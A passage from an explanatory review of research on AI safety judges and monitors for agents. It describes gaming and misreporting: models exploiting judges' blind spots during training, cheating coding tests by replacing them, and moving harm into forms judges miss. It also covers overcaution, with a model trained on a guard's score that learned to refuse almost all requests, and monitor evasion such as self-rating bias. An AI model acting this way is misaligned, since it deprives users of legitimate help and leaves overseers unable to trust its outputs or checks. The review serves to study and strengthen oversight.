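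Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such missing steps unfulfilled *obligations* in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*. They examined programming tasks in which the agent's code worked but might not be secure. With the language model GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.92% of these runs left an obligation unfulfilled, while 30.00% contained a forbidden action. In a similar run with another model, the agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login but never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working after it should have ended.

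A language model assigned these labels, and the categories are open to dispute. A missing expiry check could count as careless programming rather than unsafe behaviour by the agent. Either way, a reviewer that looks only for forbidden actions would not report it.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether models could find the missing steps. They collected 240 real agent runs, half with one to five unfulfilled obligations and half with none, and had two experienced engineers correct the labels. Claude Opus 4.8 found 48.97% of the obligations, the most of any existing model. The three existing guard models, whose training focused on harmful content and forbidden actions, each found 5.60% or less. Five strong models found 43% on average when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation, but 25% when more than sixteen did.

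A specialised guard trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 57.52% of the obligations and raised false alarms on about 11% of the clean runs. Feng and colleagues also had the guard advise a coding agent that was about to finish. On 186 tasks, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 6.5% without advice to 15.1% with it. A simple reminder to recheck security raised the share only to 8.1%, so most of the gain came from naming the missing steps. Most solutions still failed, usually because they did not work.

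### Danger that depends on who gave permission

A guard model can often judge an insult from its wording alone. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that actions are different, because the same deletion is harmless if the account's owner requested it and harmful if an intruder did. They define an action as safe only if it does what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted, and is free of outside control. If the training data does not show who granted what authority, a model can learn only surface features that tend to accompany danger, such as suspicious words.

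Studies have tested task models trained to resist hostile instructions. In one, a single word associated with attacks raised such models' refusal rate for harmless requests by up to 50%. In another, a trained model carried out account deletions in 78% of a set of attacks, although the original model had refused. The training had made the model react to certain words without teaching it who was allowed to order a deletion.

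These studies did not test separate reviewers. Such reviewers can do better if they receive the user's messages, as they do in auto mode, but those messages usually contain only part of the authorisation. They may show that the user asked for branches to be cleaned up, but not who owns the branches or whether the owner agreed.

Li and Zhao also criticise tests that record only whether a model refuses or complies. Suppose two agents tidy the same folder, one with access only to that folder and the other with access to the entire account. Both complete the task, so they score equally, although a mistake by the second could destroy far more. In one study they cite, agents kept to the authority they needed in fewer than 15% of requests, even though nobody was attacking them.

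Li and Zhao recommend *least privilege*, an old computer security principle that gives an agent only the authority its task requires. Ordinary software then checks each action against that authority, without interpreting anyone's intentions. If the agent's access key let it delete only branches the user had created, the colleague's work would be safe however the agent or its reviewer understood "old". Somebody would still have to set those limits before the agent starts, and Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody has a general way to do so for open-ended tasks. A user who asks for a clean-up may not know which branches should go until the agent has listed them.

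## How independent a separate judge is

A separate judge adds protection only if it catches harm that would otherwise get through. If it tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the task model or another judge, it may do well in tests and still stop little of the harm that occurs in use.

A judge can be "independent" in four senses. *Statistical independence* means that its errors coincide with those of the task model or another judge no more often than chance would predict. *Informational independence* means that it uses different evidence. *Independence of origin* means that its developers used different training data and a different base model (the general model they adapt into a specialised one). *Organisational independence* means that different people build and run it.

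Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a colleague's branch. A reviewer built by a rival company from a different base model is independent in origin and organisation, but it will probably make the same mistake if it receives the same list of branch names and the list doesn't show who owns them. A second copy of the agent's own model could catch the mistake if it can look up the owner.

Different organisations can also use the same language model, with the same blind spots. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that requires technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build a system and those who verify it. Two organisations could meet all three requirements and still share a model. Ghanem therefore argues that developers should measure statistical independence for each pair of builder and checker, because a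 judge may be independent of one task model and not of another.

### Why separate work fails together

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to examine their designs for failures that could affect several safeguards at once. The AEC's final design criteria, issued in 1971, include one on separating protection systems from control systems, and the NRC lists another on the independence of the protection system itself. The aim is to prevent a fault in the equipment that runs the reactor from also disabling the equipment that shuts it down.

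Some software engineers hoped to get similar protection by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority output. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, any two will fail together on one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-three succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed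 together, which would almost never happen at such low failure rates if the failures were independent. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

The same thing can happen to a task model and its judge. Let $b$ be the probability that the task model makes a harmful mistake in a given situation, and $t$ the probability that the judge misses it. Ghanem, following an older model of separately written programs, gives the probability that harm gets past both as

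$$P_{\text{escape}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(b,t).$$

The first term is the product of the two models' average error rates, which is how often both would err if their errors were independent. The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both models.

For example, suppose half of all clean-up requests are vague and half are precise. On vague requests, the agent makes a harmful deletion 10% of the time and the judge misses half of those deletions. On precise requests, the figures are 1% and 5%. Multiplying the averages, 5.5% and 27.5%, gives an estimate that 1.5% of requests lead to a harmful deletion the judge misses. The true figure is (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.05) / 2, or 2.5%. It is higher because both models do worse on vague requests, even though they share nothing else in this example.

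The example also shows how a test can understate the judge's miss rate. If a tester plants harmful deletions equally often among vague and precise requests, the judge misses 27.5% of them. But it misses 46% of the agent's own mistakes, most of which come from vague requests. Ghanem proposes the ratio of these two miss rates, here about 1.7, as a measure of how dependent the judge is on the task model. A ratio of 1 would mean that the judge and the task model fail independently.

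### Two judges, one set of misses

A developer who doubts one judge can add a second and block whatever either of them flags. Harm then gets through only if both miss it. For two judges with miss rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives the probability of a joint miss as

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 + \rho\sqrt{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_2)}.$$

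Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' misses. If it is 0, the joint rate is the product of the separate rates.

Data from *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) show that the correlation can be large. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful, without an explanation. A developer can accept its confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a stronger, more expensive judge. Lee and colleagues required about 93% confidence, which left 19.4% of the verdicts for the stronger judge. They focused on harmful answers that Jev confidently passes, because the stronger judge never receives them.

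Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30, or 11.2%. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, confidently passed 29, or 10.9%, when the researchers set aside the same share of its least confident verdicts. Both judges passed 15 of the same answers, or 5.6%. If their misses were independent, they would have shared about 3, or 1.2% (0.112 × 0.109). The observed overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. WildGuard, another open guard model, had 33 confident misses and shared 16 of them with Jev, when about 4 would be expected if the misses were independent.

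Adding Llama Guard 3 would still cut Jev's confident misses from 30 to 15, but a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect only 3 to remain.

Some of the overlap may come from the labels. If a person wrongly labels a harmless answer as harmful, every accurate judge will appear to miss it. Lee and colleagues found a hint of this in a separate audit of answers from a language model trained against Jev. Among the answers that Jev had confidently passed, people labelled ten as harmful, and even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught at most one of them. But the two annotators agreed only weakly, and none of the ten was labelled harmful by both. The strong judges may miss the same harms as Jev, or the answers may be borderline.

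A stricter confidence requirement avoids some shared misses but sends more answers to the stronger judge. At 99% confidence, Jev's confident misses fell to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but the stronger judge had to handle 63% of all answers.

### A floor that more judges cannot lower

If two judges share some misses, adding a third and a fourth may not help much. Eslamimehr models this with a common cause that affects a fraction $\gamma$ of harmful cases and may defeat every judge at once. In all other cases, the judges miss independently, with miss rates $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_n$. The probability that all of them miss is then at most

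$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2\cdots\varepsilon_n.$$

Suppose the common cause affects 2% of harmful cases and each judge otherwise misses 10%. The upper bound on the share of harmful cases that every judge misses is 11.8% with one judge, 3.0% with two, 2.1% with three and still 2.0% with ten. The judges may do better if some of them still catch cases the common cause affects, but the developer can't promise a lower figure without evidence that they do. Eslamimehr therefore recommends reducing the common cause by choosing judges from different vendors, with different training data and types of input.

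Under the model, if a single cause that always defeats both Jev and Llama Guard 3 explains their excess overlap, it must affect about 5.3% of the harmful answers. A third judge with the same weakness and similar accuracy would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.6% to 5.3%. A much less accurate judge that missed 20% of harmful answers, but independently of the other two, would lower it to 1.1%.

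Reviewers can make the same errors for reasons outside their models. If an agent's record doesn't show who owns a branch, every reviewer that relies on the record lacks that information, whoever built the reviewer. Giving one reviewer access to the ownership data would help more than adding five reviewers without it.

Methods for training safe models can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

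Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. For example, a model might learn early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims, or checking a piece of work might be about as hard as doing it. They concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training on feedback from another AI and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision are both vulnerable to those five and to a sixth. The overlap is partly explained by how easily all three methods fit into how companies already train language models.

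Other combinations overlapped less. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai judge that poor generalisation from safety training is the only condition that clearly threatens both. They argue that research should often favour methods with unusual weaknesses over methods that fail less often but under the same conditions as others. They base their ratings on theoretical argument and call them exploratory. They also leave out monitoring of deployed models, so their comparison does not directly measure how independent safety judges are, but it does suggest that a task model and a judge trained by the same methods could go wrong under the same conditions.

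### A model that judges its own actions

The least independent judge is a model rating what it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten language models rate actions depending on where the action appears in a conversation. In one format, the user presents the action in a fresh context and asks for a rating. In the other two, the model rates its own action, either in the same reply or when the user asks afterwards.

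In one test, models wrote patches, which are changes to a program, for real software problems and rated whether the patches were correct. The researchers then ran the projects' tests to find out which patches worked. They measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated the patch afterwards, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply.

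When the models judged their own patches, their ratings rose more for patches that failed than for patches that worked, so bad patches became harder to tell apart from good ones. In a safety test, the researchers hid comments in the code that tempted the model to write something insecure. In one setup, the model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when judging its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

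Telling the model who wrote the code had little effect. When the model was told in a fresh context that it or another model had written a patch, average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the conversation presented the action as the model's own, and giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce it.

This bias is easy to miss in testing. Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples collected earlier from people or other models. Even when they present these examples in the conversation as the judge's own work, the bias mostly disappears. When a model rated another model's patches in this way, the AUROC was 0.99 in both self-rating formats. A developer who relied on that test would expect 0.99 in use but get about 0.9. Any threshold set on the fixed examples would also let through more bad patches than intended.

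To find the bias, a developer has to let the model act, have it rate its own action, and compare that rating with one from a fresh context. The comparison also suggests a simple remedy, copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the existing conversation. In OpenHands' built-in analyser, the agent adds a risk rating to its own proposed action, a format similar to the one that did worst in the code test.

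A fresh context removes this bias without changing the model, so the judge doesn't always need to be a different model. But a fresh context doesn't remove errors that the model makes in every context. Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier on short, simple tasks, and the effect did not appear for every model in every setting. It is unclear how large the effect is in long sessions with current agents.

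### A fixed judge and a changing agent

A judge's error rate can also change even if the judge stays the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) collected patches from 35 versions of a coding agent that used the same basic software with different language models and settings. Three judges assessed the patches on 250 problems without running them, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The judges assessed correctness rather than safety, but tests can check verdicts about correctness.

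GPT-5 mini accepted 9.5% of one agent's failed patches and 90% of another's. All three judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, probably because those agents' mistakes look more like good work. Even after Li adjusted for which problems each agent failed, false-acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The pattern also appeared across eight versions of OpenHands on the same problems, but Li notes that a correlation across existing agents doesn't prove that greater capability causes the higher rates.

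When a company uses a judge to decide whether an update is an improvement, the judge can disagree with the tests. In tests, one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 mini judged the same change an improvement of 8.0 points, and GPT-6 Sol judged it an improvement of 9.6. Across 60 comparisons, the judges reported eight improvements that the tests could not confirm and missed three that the tests confirmed.

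A natural remedy is to measure the judge's errors on the old version and correct the new version's score accordingly. If the judge accepts a fraction $s$ of good patches and $f$ of bad ones, and accepts a fraction $q$ of all patches, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose both versions truly succeed 60% of the time. The judge accepts 85% of good patches from either version, but accepts 40% of the old version's bad patches and 50% of the new version's. It then accepts 67% of the old version's patches and 71% of the new version's, a false improvement of 4 points. If we correct the new score with the old error rates, we get (0.71 − 0.40) / 0.45 = 69%, a false improvement of 9 points. The correction more than doubles the error because it only works if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. In Li's data, such corrections raised the average error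 in a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Some companies regularly rerun a judge on a fixed set of labelled examples to check that it still works. Li notes that this can reveal a change in the judge but not in the outputs it assesses, and recommends that people or tests check a sample of current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. The judge can't replace much of this checking. With 80 labelled tasks, adding its verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

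If safety judges behave the same way, the miss rate a company measures for an action reviewer with one agent may not hold for the next. A more capable agent might cause fewer accidents but explain away the remaining ones more convincingly. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Claude Code does, should help with that, but it would not help if the actions themselves look more reasonable.

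### How much independence is worth

A second judge can still be useful if it isn't independent of the first. If either judge can block an action, the two together miss no more unsafe actions than the better one misses alone, however their errors are correlated. But they also raise more false alarms, because the system now blocks any action that either judge flags.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the original specification to coding agents that used 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Even so, letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

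Of the 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs, 11,844 never failed. The average of 131 failures comes entirely from the other 5,452, which must have failed about 416 times each. A trio can fail only when at least two of its members do, so these trios failed on nearly all of the 429 shared inputs. Voting eliminated failures in about two thirds of the trios and removed few of the shared failures in the rest. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

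A judge's accuracy also matters, and a strong judge from the task model's family may be better than a weak one from outside it. In Li's tests, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of failed patches from the typical agent, compared with about 66% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it also rejected more good patches. The evidence that judges favour their own family is mixed. In a separate set of web tasks, a judge based on Claude 3.7 accepted Claude's failures 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Most other same-family comparisons showed no clear difference.

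The best judge to use alone may not be the best one to add to an existing judge. Suppose a company's current reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions. A strong candidate from the same model family misses only 50, but 40 of them are among those 100. A weak but independent candidate misses 200, of which 20 are among the 100. The strong candidate is a far better replacement because it lets through 50 harmful actions instead of 200, but the weak one is a better addition because the pair lets through 20 instead of 40. To choose between them, the company has to test both candidates on the harmful actions its current reviewer misses, and count their false alarms too.

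A judge from a different vendor may still share many of the model's errors. Ghanem notes that vendors train on much of the same public text and code, and cites Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. People can also miss what a model misses. In Anthropic's study of approval requests, testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, less than half their overall refusal rate, apparently because those commands looked harmless to people too.

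Judges that work in different ways can share fewer failures. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A filter that checks distances and forces can prevent a collision but can't detect that the knife makes the situation dangerous. A language model may recognise the danger but react too slowly to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues argue for using both, but they don't measure how much the failures overlap.

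Ordinary software can also check some rules without a language model. Ghanem notes that a tool for detecting memory errors doesn't share language models' tendencies, so it can catch errors that all of them are likely to miss. But it finds only the kinds of error it was written to detect. Similarly, limiting the agent to branches that the user created would still let it delete the user's unfinished work.

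## What happens when a model is trained against its safety judge

A judge's measured miss rate applies to the outputs it was tested on, but training a model with the judge's score as a reward changes the model's outputs. Answers that score well become more common, including unsafe ones that the judge mistakes for safe. The same selection effect makes a safety critic underestimate the risk of the actions a policy prefers.

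Suppose a coding agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. In 990 of these it deletes a colleague's branch, and in the other 10 it renames one to something nobody will look for. The judge misses 2% of the deletions and all of the renamings, about 30 harmful actions in total, so its miss rate is 3%. The developer keeps the same judge and penalises every action it flags, until only 10 deletions remain. If there are still 10 renamings, the judge now misses about half of the remaining harmful actions. If the renamings rise to 90, it misses about 90%.

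### How training finds a judge's errors

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied which of a judge's errors a model finds first in training. The judges compared answers to maths problems with a reference answer, so a program could check every verdict. Six of the seven judges were 93% to 99% accurate on the task model's own answers, averaging their accuracy on right and wrong answers. Yet some of them accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:".

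Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to predict which pattern of worthless answer will spread first. At their 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time receives about 2.3 rewards per step. One that makes up 4% and that the judge accepts 60% of the time receives about 6.1, so it should spread first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest product in all 12, but it had the highest judge error rate in only 6.

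The researchers had planted these patterns in the model's earlier training because it otherwise produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. The experiment shows which of a judge's errors a model is likely to find during training, but not how often an ordinary model would find one. It also shows that a judge with higher overall accuracy can be exploited more often. Of two related judges, the model exploited the 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs and the 93.3% accurate judge in only one run.

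The errors can also be subtler. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths with judges that had no reference answer. With one pairing of model and judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 59%. Training the same model on the true labels raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the lack of improvement was due to the judge. Another judge accepted a fluent solution that was right until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

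In maths, a developer can track the gap between what the judge accepts and what is correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) does this with an answer key that isn't used in training. Safety rarely has an answer key, so a rising pass rate is harder to interpret.

### What a rising pass rate can mean

When a model is trained against its safety judge, the pass rate rises if the model becomes safer. It also rises if the model learns to write answers that score just below the judge's threshold, where mistakes are common, or if the remaining harm shifts to kinds the judge doesn't detect.

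The safety score also rises if the model refuses everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small language model with the Qwen team's own guard model as the judge. In the first version, an answer earned 1 point if the guard labelled it safe and nothing otherwise. Outside judges then rated at least 99.7% of the test answers safe, but the model refused about 97% of requests, compared with 13% before training. Most of the test requests were harmful, but a rate that high means the model was refusing harmless ones too.

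The second version also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. The refusal rate fell to about 5%, and the model became much safer than before training, though the outside judges' ratings differed. WildGuard rated 98% of the answers safe, and a large general-purpose Qwen model rated 87% safe. The team did not use its own guard for these measurements, because the model had been trained to score well on it.

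### Answers close to the threshold

If the safety reward is yes-or-no with a 50% threshold, an answer with an estimated 49% risk of harm earns as much as one with a 1% risk. If riskier answers also tend to be more helpful, a model trained for both safety and helpfulness will drift towards the threshold. If the judge's estimates are right, a filter with the same threshold will show all the answers just below it, though nearly half are harmful, and block all those just above it, though about half are harmless.

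Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, express this as a formula for the value of an answer in a system with a filter:

$$
U = \begin{cases} u - t & \text{if } t < \tau \text{ (shown)} \\ -\lambda(1-t) & \text{if } t \ge \tau \text{ (blocked)} \end{cases}
$$

Here $u$ is how useful the answer is to the user, $t$ is the estimated probability that it is unsafe, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The penalty is 1 for showing an unsafe answer and $\lambda$ for blocking a safe one. For a given usefulness, the value is lowest around the threshold. It falls as the risk rises towards the threshold, then rises again past it because the filter is less likely to be blocking something harmless.

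Their method, *Boundary Guidance*, trains a model to keep its answers away from the threshold on either side. The training reward is

$$
R = \begin{cases} u - t & \text{if } t < 0.5 \\ u + t & \text{if } t \ge 0.5. \end{cases}
$$

Llama Guard 2 supplied the risk estimate, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the usefulness score. Ball and Haupt trained four models this way. They also tried two rewards without the usefulness score. One used only the guard's estimate and favoured answers far from the threshold on either side. The other rewarded riskier answers when the guard classified the prompt as unsafe, so that the filter could catch them more easily.

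GPT-4.1 graded the systems on 1,000 new prompts, with the filter in place. The table gives average helpfulness (from 1 to 4) and then average harmfulness (from 0 to 3).

| Model | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Guard's estimate only | Riskier answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 1.88 / 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.48 / 0.29 |
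| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.41 / 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.52 / 0.27 |

Boundary Guidance made all four models less harmful. It made the smallest model and Gemma slightly more helpful, and the changes for the other two may be noise. Training on the guard's estimate alone worked about as well for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything.

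These results are good evidence for training a model and its filter as one system, but weaker evidence that avoiding the threshold produced the improvement. Ball and Haupt did not measure how many answers lay near the threshold before or after training, and did not compare their reward with one that simply favours low risk.

### A reward for being clearly unsafe

Ball and Haupt describe their training reward as the value formula with $\lambda = 1$, "up to constants", plus a usefulness term. But the change affects only blocked answers, so it alters how blocked answers compare with those that users see. The next table shows this for answers with a usefulness of 1.

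| Estimated risk | Value to users and society | Training reward | Reward from the guard's estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (shown) | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 0.45 (shown) | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 0.55 (blocked) | −0.45 | 1.55 | −0.45 |
| 0.95 (blocked) | −0.05 | 1.95 | −0.05 |

The training reward is highest for the clearly unsafe answer, even though the clearly safe answer is best by the value formula. Any blocked answer earns more reward than a visible answer of the same usefulness. The reward also counts a blocked answer's full usefulness, although nobody reads it.

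The trained models don't seem to have followed this incentive far. If they had, the filter would have blocked many more answers and helpfulness would have dropped. The reward model may have given harmful answers low usefulness scores, and training also penalised the models for moving far from their original behaviour.

When the reward did push models that way (last column of the results table), blocked answers from the largest model rose from 33 to 305 out of 1,000. The filter still missed some of the newly explicit answers, including cheerful advice on cheating in a maths exam. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and all four became less helpful.

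A model trained with such a reward depends on its filter. If a developer publishes the model without the filter, or replaces it with one that has different blind spots, users may see answers that the model learned to write while a filter was there to block them. Tests with the filter switched on can't reveal this. The simulated drone depended on its safety filter in a similar way, but it lost most of its score when researchers removed the filter, whereas this model would lose safety.

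Using the value formula as the reward would help, but only when the prompt has a useful safe answer. A plain refusal has a value of about 0, because its usefulness and risk are both about 0. An answer so harmful that the filter is certain to block it also has a value of 0, so the formula does not reward a model for refusing instead of relying on the filter.

### Less harm, but more of it hidden

Lee and colleagues directly measured whether training against a judge shifts harm into answers the judge fails to detect. They trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On other prompts, the reward was higher the less an answer looked like a refusal. Each run produced 76,800 answers. Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, labelled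 answers for measurement but did not influence training.

The researchers tracked harmful answers that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. The *share* of passed harm is the number of these answers divided by all harmful answers, and the *amount* is the same number divided by all answers to harmful prompts. In the example of the renamed branches, if the renamings stay at 10, the share rises from 3% to about half, while the amount falls from 30 to 10 per 100,000 actions.

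The table shows Qwen3Guard's labels for four runs with Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell compares the first 50 training steps with the second half of training.

| Reward | Answers to harmful prompts that were harmful | Share of harm confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, main run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's probability, repeat | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
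| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, repeat | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

In the main run, 10,000 answers to harmful prompts would have included 1,030 harmful ones early in training, and Jev would have confidently passed 148 of them. Later in training, 300 would have been harmful, and Jev would have confidently passed 54. The share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% to 18% because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed. A developer who looked only at that share would conclude that the model was learning to fool the judge, although users would have seen less of both kinds of harm.

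The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. According to the other reference judge, it fell in 10 of the 11. The runs covered both language models, two versions of Jev and several training settings.

The yes-or-no reward came from the same judge. An answer earned 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. With this reward, passed harm rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. An ordinary benchmark would not have shown this increase. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compliance fell from 28.7% for the original model to about 16% to 17% for the two yes-or-no models.

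The form of the reward changes what the model can learn. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight answers to a harmful prompt received the same reward in 92% of cases, so the model learned nothing from them. In the other 8%, the differences between rewards were much larger than with the probability reward.

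This evidence comes from two runs with one model. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with about 1 point on the others. With the second reference judge, the overall increase was smaller and there was no significant change on the health prompts.

Relying on one reference judge can also hide a problem. Lee and colleagues trained Llama with WildGuard's probability as the reward instead of Jev's. In one of the two runs, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% when measured by gpt-oss-120b but barely changed when measured by Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 answers from late in training behind the increase as unsafe.

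### What people found in the flagged answers

Lee and colleagues then had two people check 200 answers from the end of two of the training runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only eight of these (13.3%) received a final human label of "harmful", as did about 11% of those with Qwen3Guard's strongest warning. Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, had overstated the harm in the answers Jev passed seven- to ninefold.

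If that ratio held in the main run, the true amount at the end would be closer to 0.07% than to 0.54%. The conclusion that passed harm fell depends on whether the overstatement was the same at the start, but the audit covered only the last 50 steps. It also did not cover the yes-or-no or WildGuard runs, so their increases could be mostly borderline answers. The 13.3% rises to 33.3% if a "harmful" label from either annotator is enough.

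Even where training reduced harm, it made the models' answers to ordinary instructions less preferred. In pairwise comparisons, another model preferred the answers of the two main Llama models to the original's only 23% and 34% of the time. When Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness score to the reward for ordinary prompts, these figures rose to 59% and 53%. With this change, compliance on HarmBench was at most 3.3%. The change also helped the Qwen model, but its answers were still preferred less often than the original's, and it refused many more borderline but harmless requests.

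Safety also varied within a run. One model trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts complied with 73% of HarmBench requests after 100 steps, far more than before training, but with only 8% by the end. A developer who tested only the final model would miss this instability.

### Random errors and learnable ones

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) distinguishes a judge's accuracy from how easily a model can learn the judge's errors. The paper studies *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. Its judges are monitors that check for this behaviour rather than for harmful content, but the training problem is the same.

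The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with loopholes. In the main one, the model wrote programs to solve coding problems and could cheat by replacing the tests that graded them. A program earned 0.5 points for running and another 3 for passing the tests. Each flagged answer lost 3 points. Every condition used ten runs, each with the training data in a different random order, and the study had 670 runs in total.

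One of the two realistic monitors was a larger language model that read the answers and was 86% accurate before training. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it was 76% accurate. Most runs with either monitor still ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy both prevented cheating and preserved the model's coding ability as well as or better than realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

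Their explanation is that random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so a cheat is equally likely to go undetected whatever the answer looks like. A real monitor's errors depend on features of the answer, and training can make those features more common.

Part of the advantage could simply come from catching more cheats, which a monitor's accuracy doesn't determine. Before training, the language-model judge caught 67% of cheats with few false alarms, while the 90% simulated monitor caught 90%. A cheat that passed the tests earned 3.5 points before penalties, and against the 90% monitor it averaged 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and drew a false alarm 10% of the time, so it averaged more, at about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

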